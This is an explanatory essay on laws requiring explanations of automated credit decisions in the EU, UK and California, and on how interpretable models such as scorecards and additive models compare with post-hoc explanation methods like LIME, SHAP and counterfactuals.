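The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.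 For someone refused an ordinary loan, this is the most complete of the provisions, because the same clause provides an explanation and a way to contest the decision.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The controller | The person whose data it uses | Notice of fully automated decisions and an explanation of their logic | May 2018 |
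| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A consumer who asks | An explanation of the assessment and a review | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | An affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

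### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

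The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which classify high-risk systems, set the requirements for them, and list the obligations of their providers and deployers. Article 13 is one of these requirements, so providers of credit scoring software do not have to comply with it until December 2027. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and this duty is postponed until the same date.

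Kowalski reports that the Act's notice duties for chatbots and AI-generated content started in August 2026, though the deadline for marking such content was briefly extended. But an applicant refused by a bank must still rely on the GDPR to learn that the bank used a scoring model.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The article is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had told consumers to expect the right on that date, but that was before the Omnibus. However, Article 86 applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain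 until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have listed the right among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. The applicant's reading fits the wording better, but a court will have to decide.

The GDPR duties have not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR. According to Kowalski, the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026.

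### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They no longer need one of the three justifications that the EU version requires.

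In exchange, they must provide safeguards. The bank must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. This list does not include an explanation, but British law still contains the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider Dun & Bradstreet when interpreting that right, but they don't have to follow it. A British applicant may therefore have to argue again the point that CK won.

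In California, businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including lending, must comply with rules from the state's privacy agency from January 2027. A consumer can ask how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. Unlike in the EU, the business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to a regulator or a court.

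The rules also define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. An officer who always follows the score would not qualify. A business that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has some reason to choose a system its staff can understand.

However, California's rules may do little for the refused loan applicant. The privacy law they are based on exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so much of a bank's loan file is probably exempt. The applicant would instead depend on the federal rules on refusal notices, which require a lender to give the specific main reasons and not just say that the applicant's score was too low.

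### What legal experts made of technical explanations

These laws require explanations that are clear, meaningful or comprehensible, but none of them names a method of producing one. *The explanation dialogues* tested some common methods on experts in AI and law, using an invented case in which a bank used an opaque model to decide on a credit application. The experts were shown several post-hoc explanations of the result. The study collected nine valid questionnaires and included six follow-up interviews.

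One of the methods was SHAP, which gives each input a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output, so that the contributions can be added together. Another presented contrastive explanations, which show similar cases that received a different result, much as the CJEU later suggested. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let the applicant exercise their rights, which is also the test that the CJEU adopted.

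The experts also worried that the bank and the applicant might want different things from an explanation. A bank that chooses the explanation method can pick one that makes its decision look reasonable. The researchers chose a small group of participants for their expertise, so the study cannot show how common these views are among lawyers. But if specialists struggled with the explanations, an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better, and the GDPR requires that the applicant be able to understand them.

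The study did not test interpretable models, so it does not show that experts would have preferred them. It warns that these models may also be too complex for ordinary people and need explaining.

### Whether any of these laws favours interpretable models

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it covers how providers design a system as well as what they tell people about it. But it requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, enough for the deployer to interpret the output. A provider could argue that it complies if its instructions explain that a credit score of 540 means a 12% risk of default and list the groups of borrowers for whom that estimate is unreliable. The loan officer could then interpret the score without knowing how the model calculated it.

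The GDPR leaves the choice of model to the bank, but gives it a stronger reason to choose an interpretable one. The explanation must describe what the controller "actually applied", and a post-hoc explanation may not be faithful to the model. A bank that relied on one would risk giving a false account of its own decision, and might not know that it had. With a scorecard, the bank can read the reasons directly from the model and prove them to a court.

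Yet an interpretable model would not necessarily have helped CK. The agency described a method that sounds simple, which gave equal weight to certain facts about her. But CK lacked a true account of how the agency had reached the result that lost her the contract, and the agency could have withheld that just as easily with a simple model.

The Digital Omnibus may even discourage lenders from switching to interpretable models. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline* explains that the high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its old neural network could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely, while one that replaced it with a readable scorecard in 2028 would probably have to comply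 with all of them.

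## How interpretable models are built and how accurate they are

A bank can fit a readable scorecard to its records of past borrowers, much as it would fit a neural network, instead of writing the scorecard by hand. Software that trains an opaque model mainly minimizes error, while software that builds an interpretable model also penalizes larger models.

### Error plus a penalty for size

Rudin expresses this as a formula. From a chosen family of models, such as all possible decision trees, the software picks the model *f* with the lowest value of

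(number of cases that *f* misclassifies ÷ *n*) + λ × size(*f*)

Here *n* is the number of past cases in the training data, so the first part is the share of those cases that the model gets wrong. The size of a rule list is the number of rules, and the size of a decision tree is the number of endings. The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule or ending. If λ is 0.01, the software will add a rule only if it raises accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point. With records of 10,000 loans, the longer model must get at least 100 more of them right.

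The penalty also limits how long the model can get. Suppose 6% of past borrowers defaulted. A model with no rules that approves everyone is wrong about those 6%, so its value is 0.06. A model with seven rules would have a value of at least 0.07 even if it made no mistakes, so the best model can't have more than six. A bank would probably set λ much lower. It would also want to count a default as worse than turning away a good customer, which this formula does not do.

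Developers have to choose λ themselves, by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. They may give up less than it seems, because extra rules often fit chance patterns in the old records, and a shorter model can be just as accurate on new applicants.

Finding the best model is hard because the number of possible rule lists or trees is enormous. Older methods, such as the 1984 decision tree algorithm CART, repeatedly add whichever condition helps most at that moment, then remove those that don't help. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. If a bank tries a decision tree built this way and gets poor predictions, it is hard to tell whether simple models are inadequate for its data or the algorithm missed a good one. Either way, the bank could tick the ICO's box for having considered an interpretable model.

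In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) distinguish families of models by what they show the reader. Some show rules, some show how much each input matters, and others compare a case with particular examples.

### Rule lists and decision trees

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, finds the best possible rule list and proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value. It does this without trying every list, because its designers proved theorems that let it discard huge groups of lists at once. Rudin reports that it took less than a minute on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It produced three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

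1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

If no rule applies, the model predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a secret tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors.

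A readable list can still be unfair. This one predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offences, but not for a woman of the same age who also has none. A reader can at least see this difference and object to it.

Similar software exists for decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested one such program, GOSDT, which searches for provably optimal trees but works only with yes-or-no inputs. A bank would first have to turn a figure like income into questions such as "Is it above €30,000?", and if it chose the threshold badly, even the best tree built from those questions could perform poorly.

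A small change in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. Rudin considers this an advantage because it suggests that many equally good trees exist and that an expert can choose the most sensible. It could be a disadvantage for an applicant if the bank retrained its model every month and gave a new reason for refusal each time.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up points, so it can weigh favourable factors against unfavourable ones, unlike a rule list, which stops at the first rule that fits. People have made scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, when a criminological model for predicting parole violations added points for being a "recent immigrant". Doctors have since developed hundreds of them.

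A scoring system for the bank might have four lines:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | −3 |
| Debt above 40% of income | −2 |
| Account older than five years | +2 |
| Steady income | +1 |

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. If all four facts apply to an applicant, the score is −3 − 2 + 2 + 1 = −2, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can check the sum and see that either of two changes would reverse the decision. Reducing the debt to 40% of income would raise the score to 0. Once the missed payment no longer counted as recent, the score would be +1.

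A regulator could check the whole model almost as easily. Four yes-or-no facts allow for only 16 kinds of applicant, and the bank approves seven and refuses nine. It refuses everyone who has both a recent missed payment and high debt. Steady income changes the decision only for applicants with a recent missed payment, an older account and no high debt. The bank may not have intended this, and it is hard to see from the point values alone.

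RiskSLIM, another program that Rudin describes, chooses the facts and their points from data. It minimises the average logistic loss plus λ times the number of facts with nonzero points. Logistic loss, the measure of error in logistic regression, penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one. Each point value must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and facts with a value of 0 drop out of the scorecard.

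RiskSLIM searches among scorecards with whole-number weights. This is a much harder mathematical problem than running an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the results, but Rudin reports that rounding tends to produce inaccurate models. This is partly because rounding can remove facts that matter together. If five facts each have a weight of 0.4, rounding removes all five, although their combined effect may be large. With a moderate number of inputs, RiskSLIM finds the best scorecard, or one close to it, within a few minutes, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build one by hand.

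### Additive models

The scorecard treats an applicant whose debt is 41% of income the same as one whose debt is 90%, and treats both quite differently from one at 39%. A generalised additive model avoids such jumps by replacing the points with curves. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For a loan, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of default. The x's are the inputs, such as debt and account age, and each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution. β₀ is the starting value. The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added. This scale is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

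Suppose the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The applicant's missed payment adds 0.9, and debt equal to 45% of income adds 0.7. An account age of six years subtracts 0.4, and a steady income subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.2, or a risk of about 23%. Working this out takes a calculator, but the bank can still show the applicant exactly how much each factor contributed.

The bank can also graph each curve, with the input along the bottom and its contribution up the side. The curve for debt might be almost flat up to 30% of income and then climb steeply. *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (2019) explains that additive models are usually more accurate than linear ones because they can fit curves like this instead of only straight lines.

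*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022) calls additive models "modular" because people can interpret one part independently of the rest. It cites a 2015 study by Caruana and others in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared less likely to die than other patients because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care based on this prediction would have put them in danger. A lender could find a similar pattern if borrowers who had once asked for help with repayments seemed unusually safe because the lender had reduced their instalments. In an additive model, this would show up as a curve or bar pointing the wrong way, and someone who knew the business could question it.

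The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs, for example when high debt matters more for people with new accounts. These improvements also make the model larger. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) counted an average of 2,278 components in EBMs fitted to real-world data, most of them entries in the tables behind the curves. More compact interpretable models had between 94 and 140. A loan officer could study an EBM's graphs one by one but could not hold the whole model in mind, which makes it decomposable but hardly simulatable in Lipton's terms.

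### Prototypes and named concepts

Points and curves are interpretable only if their inputs are meaningful. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and a single word means little, so interpretable models for images and text must first create meaningful units.

Rudin describes a prototype network that identifies birds by comparing them with examples. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as a typical head or typical feathers for each species. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network calculates its classification from these comparisons, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation. But it learns its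 own measure of similarity, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it matched their colour, their shape or the lighting.

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of examples. One part estimates whether each concept is present, and another part, often a simple weighted sum, makes the prediction from those estimates. If the bank also read applicants' letters, the concepts might be "has lost a job" and "expects a payment soon". As *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains, people can inspect the concepts and correct them while the model is in use. A loan officer who saw that the model had wrongly detected a job loss could switch that concept off and get a new score.

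Someone must first choose concepts that people can understand and that contain enough information for the task. *Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the fixed list of concepts with written captions and trains the classifier separately from the part that writes them. This separation addresses the well-known problem of information bypassing the concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit that predicts a concept may also contain other information. The number for "has lost a job" could also reflect the applicant's spelling, and the final score would then depend on spelling without users being able to see it. Switching off the concept would also remove that unrelated information. They add a term to the training objective that pushes each unit to keep only information relevant to its own concept.

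Some designers deliberately let information bypass the concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strict bottlenecks reduce performance, so hybrid models add an unnamed channel alongside the named concepts. The concepts explain less of a prediction when it relies more on that channel.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had not found a high-stakes application that required a fully opaque model, although she had worked on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim was strongest for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns with meaningful headings, like a bank's loan records.

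One of her examples is a 2018 competition held by the US credit scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model won a prize even though the competition had asked for opaque ones.

Rudin also gave a reason to expect such results. Data are finite and noisy, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. She calls the models that come close to the best one the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. But the argument depends on how good the best model is. Rudin's example of a standard for comparison was boosted decision trees, which add up many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. If a new method does much better than that standard, simple models may no longer come close to the best.

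That seems to have happened. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a continuously updated leaderboard for tabular methods. They kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier research, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and unrealistic tasks. Each method receives an Elo rating, as chess players do. A 400-point lead means a method should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. The table shows some October 2026 ratings from *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models. "Combined" means a weighted combination of several versions of the same method.

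| Method | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, pretrained neural network | 1,957 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Opaque, neural network | 1,476 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,410 |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Interpretable, additive | 1,254 |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable, additive | 1,220 |
| Random forest, default settings | Opaque, many trees | 1,000 |
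| Linear model, tuned and combined | Interpretable if it has few inputs | 988 |

RealMLP has the highest rating of the methods on the original leaderboard in June 2025, 221 points above the combined EBM. Kumo-Tabular is 703 points above the combined EBM, which means it should win about 98% of comparisons between the two. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of other tables. Such a model takes the past cases and a new one as input and makes a prediction without further training. The combined EBM's rating slightly overstates how well an interpretable model performs, because a combination of several EBMs is harder to read than one.

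Elo ratings show how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabAbax* also gives each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, which is 21% for the combined EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM is not far behind boosted trees by this measure. Rudin said in 2019 that tuning could matter more than the choice of algorithm, and this is still true of boosted trees and EBMs. LightGBM gains 227 Elo points from tuning and combination, which is more than its lead over the EBM. Tuning doesn't explain the lead of the foundation models, which achieve their ratings with default settings.

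In other recent comparisons, EBMs were about as accurate as boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* tested six methods on 40 datasets and measured AUC, which for loans would be the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. EBMs averaged 0.919, and two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, both averaged 0.917. The compact models, which are more readable and have around a hundred components, averaged between 0.905 and 0.912, at most 0.014 below EBMs.

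The simplest models sometimes do far worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to XGBoost's 0.716, but on another it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so logistic regression's low score there came from its linear form rather than its interpretability. A bank that tested only logistic regression might wrongly conclude that it needed an opaque model.

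The bank would have to try several interpretable models, because it can't look up which one to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, such as borrowers who will default and borrowers who won't, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. Training also took considerably longer when the software forced models to be short.

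In some high-stakes uses, extra complexity seems to add almost no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other methods for detecting heart disease from survey answers. In the main comparison, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. TabICL is an older foundation model, rated only 1,303 on the October leaderboard, so the result doesn't show how well the leading ones would perform.

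Predicting loan default may be more like predicting heart disease than like a typical benchmark task. Whether someone repays depends on future illness, divorce and redundancy, which no application form records, and this limits how accurate any model can be. *TabAbax* acknowledges that its model's training data leave out many noisy problems of this kind, and that the model may therefore do less well on them. TabArena also excludes data in which time matters. A bank trains its model on past borrowers and applies it to future ones, perhaps in a recession, so a model's lead on the leaderboard may not hold when a bank uses it.

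Equally accurate models can make different decisions. In the heart disease study, the tree-based methods' predictions correlated with the EBM's at about 0.99, but the foundation models' predictions did so at only 0.83. If the same were true of credit, a bank could switch from an EBM to an equally accurate foundation model and turn down noticeably different applicants.

Rudin's statement therefore needs updating even for tabular data. The best opaque models now beat the best-known interpretable ones on most public benchmarks, so a bank can't assume that it would lose no accuracy by choosing a scorecard. But benchmark results don't show that a particular decision requires an opaque model. To find out, the bank would have to fit both kinds to its own records, test them on borrowers from later years, and count how many more defaults the opaque model catches. If it caught only three more per 10,000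 loans, it would be hard to argue that the bank needs the opaque model.

### Accuracy on images and text

In 2019, Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but thought that some forms of interpretability could be added without losing those gains. She reported that the prototype networks built up to then were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were derived from, but harder to train.

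High accuracy in a concept model is hard to interpret because of the leakage described above. *Caption Bottleneck Models* cites earlier work in which information bypassed the concepts, giving high accuracy but unfaithful explanations. For example, a model that appears to diagnose pneumonia from "fluid in the lung" and "enlarged heart" might match an opaque network's accuracy because it uses something else in the X-ray. A fair comparison would measure the model's accuracy when it can use only the concepts, and the survey's account of strict bottlenecks suggests that this accuracy would be lower.

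*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) observes that many existing methods for text classifiers use only one set of concepts, near the output of the network. A bank that sorted complaints with such a model could see which concepts led to the label "urgent", but not how earlier layers had derived those concepts from the customer's words. *Gated Concept Adapters* places concept units at several layers to show more of the process, but the network forms these concepts itself, so people have to work out what they mean.

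### Language models that are interpretable by design

Researchers are now applying the same ideas to language models. The largest attempt described here is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. To build it, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with them. They then placed a concept layer just before the model's output.

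The layer splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model formed itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at once. A developer can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

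This makes only the last step of the calculation readable. An ordinary neural network, which nobody can read, still determines which concepts are active. Concepts account for about 89% of the scores in the finished model, but some of them have no names, so the share that a person could put into words is smaller. The developers considered removing the remainder so that the scores would depend entirely on concepts, but they kept it because the model performed considerably worse without it.

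Steerling-8B is weaker than many opaque models of its size. Before it was trained to follow instructions, it averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, about 11% below the average of six comparison models, which ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, 26% below the average of five comparison models. LLaMA3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, averaged 55.4% on the same six tests.

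Differences in training also contribute to the gap. The comparison models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of the weak results to too little mathematics and code in their data. To isolate the effect of the concept layer, they trained smaller models with and without it, and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Models trained with more computing power also matched their concepts to the right words more closely, mainly because they had trained on more text. These trends are encouraging, but each rests on only four levels of computing power, all far below what the largest models use.

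Making more of the network readable seems to take much more training compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe the ParityTransformer, which has a bottleneck in every layer that lets the model use only a few features out of a very large set. They estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer needs 8 to 14 times as much training compute as an ordinary model of similar ability. It needed 20 billion tokens of text to roughly match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. They also cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for models in which most of the connection weights are zero.

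The ParityTransformer's features have no names, so researchers have to infer their meanings from the text that activates them. Mack and colleagues found that, on several tests of interpretability, these features did at least as well as features that a separate tool extracts from an ordinary model after training. But the model is about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and is far too weak to handle a bank's correspondence.

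Rudin's statement therefore doesn't apply to work that needs a capable language model, because no interpretable model of comparable ability is available. A bank could still limit the opaque model to extracting facts from an applicant's letter, such as a new job or a disputed debt. An employee would check these facts against the letter before the bank entered them into a scorecard. The extraction would remain opaque, but the employee could correct its mistakes, and anyone could see how the scorecard led from the facts to a refusal.

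## Why interpretable models are preferred to later explanations, and the objections

A bank that keeps an opaque model because it predicts defaults better still has to tell applicants why it refused them. It needs a post-hoc explanation, which for credit decisions usually comes from one of three methods. LIME fits a simple model around a single decision, SHAP divides the output among the inputs, and counterfactual methods search for a change that would reverse the decision.

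### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work on any model, however complicated, because it uses only the model's outputs. Suppose the bank's neural network puts an applicant's risk of default at 24%, and the bank refuses the loan. LIME then takes five steps:

1. It creates several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly altering the real applicant's figures.
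2. It runs the network on each of them and records the estimated risk.
3. It gives each imaginary applicant a weight, which is smaller the more they differ from the real one.
4. It fits a short linear model to these results, so that errors on close neighbours count most.
5. It presents the weights in the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* with the lowest value of

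L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the network, π is the set of closeness weights, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The formula resembles the one for building an interpretable model, which also adds an error to a penalty for size. But LIME measures error against the network's outputs rather than against what borrowers did.

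LIME can reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that labeled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

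The method also has limits, which its designers acknowledge. If the network's output changes very irregularly even among close neighbours, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

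Suppose the network uses only two facts. Its average output is a 10% risk. Among people with a recent missed payment the average is 14%, among people with high debt it is 12%, and for people with both it is 24%. The refused applicant has both. How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP takes the average over the possible orders:

| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
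|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 4 points | 10 points |
| High debt first | 12 points | 2 points |
| Average | 8 points | 6 points |

The contributions add up to the output, since 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. For a model with *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of other inputs, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, and the sum covers every possible S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

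Most models can't run with an input missing, so the explanation software fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results. It usually assumes that the inputs are independent, which can produce an imaginary applicant who is 19 and has had an account for 30 years. The explanation of a real refusal then depends partly on the network's outputs for applicants who could not exist.

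SHAP has a mathematical justification. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up the contributions of the inputs, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must contribute zero, and if the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, that input's contribution must not fall.

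### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual explanation into another minimisation problem. The software looks for altered data x′ that make this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real data are x, and y′ is the output that would have led to approval. The first part penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises large changes to x. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

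The software measures distance by dividing the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If debt typically varies by €4,000 and account age by three years, cutting debt by €2,000 is a distance of 0.5, while waiting three years is a distance of 1. If either change would secure the loan, the software chooses the cut in debt. With this measure, it also tends to change a few inputs rather than make small changes to many.

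The search can produce different counterfactuals depending on where it starts, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests giving people several of them. The bank can check any of them by running the network on the altered data. It has no equally direct way to check the weights that LIME produces.

But the distance formula doesn't measure what is easy for a particular person. Rudin points out that one applicant might find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and that the bank would have to ask them. An applicant's answer might also change once they tried.

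### Rudin's argument from faithfulness

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the network in every case, the bank could discard the network and use the explanation, which people can read. A separate explanation is therefore needed only if it differs from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and the bank may not know which ones. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem because it is its own explanation. Lundberg and Lee agree that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

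The argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the model, as LIME's do. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations and exact SHAP values, because leaving a lot out doesn't make them false. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly right about the one change it describes. Exact SHAP values add up to the model's actual output, although many different models could produce the same values.

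Other researchers define faithfulness less strictly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, even if it omits the rest. By this standard, a post-hoc explanation of one refusal could be faithful without being able to replace the network. Rudin's argument proves that a separate explanation must differ from the model, but not that it must be wrong about anything that matters to the applicant.

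Someone still has to check whether the explanation is accurate, which is hard with an opaque model because there is usually no correct list of reasons to compare it with. If LIME gives a strange weight to account age, the fault could be in the original model or in LIME's approximation of it, so the developers have to investigate both. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A bank that followed this advice would have to write "our system often refuses people with high debt" instead of "we refused you because of your debt", and the applicant would be right to find that less satisfying.

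### Disagreement and manipulation

In practice, explanation methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it. In a later survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses were from people who either used an arbitrary rule to settle disagreements, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

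Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs by importance in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. The four-line scorecard shows how this can happen. It takes off 3 points for a recent missed payment and 2 for high debt. For a linear model like this, a SHAP value is the number of points multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If 20% of all past borrowers had a missed payment and 30% had high debt, the missed payment gets −3 × 0.8 = −2.4 and the debt gets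 −2 × 0.7 = −1.4. If the bank instead compares the applicant with other refused applicants, of whom 70% had a missed payment and 40% had high debt, the values become −0.9 and −1.2, and debt becomes the main reason.

Neither answer is a mistake, so this defends the methods well, but it is weaker as a defence of a bank that uses them. The bank can choose the comparison, and the applicant may never learn that the bank had a choice. If the bank uses a scorecard, it can avoid this problem by sending the applicant the points themselves.

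A dishonest organisation could go further and manipulate the explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model could base its decisions on race alone while both methods produced explanations that made it look innocuous. Counterfactuals allow a simpler deception. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that when several counterfactuals are valid, a company can often choose one that leaves out a sensitive attribute.

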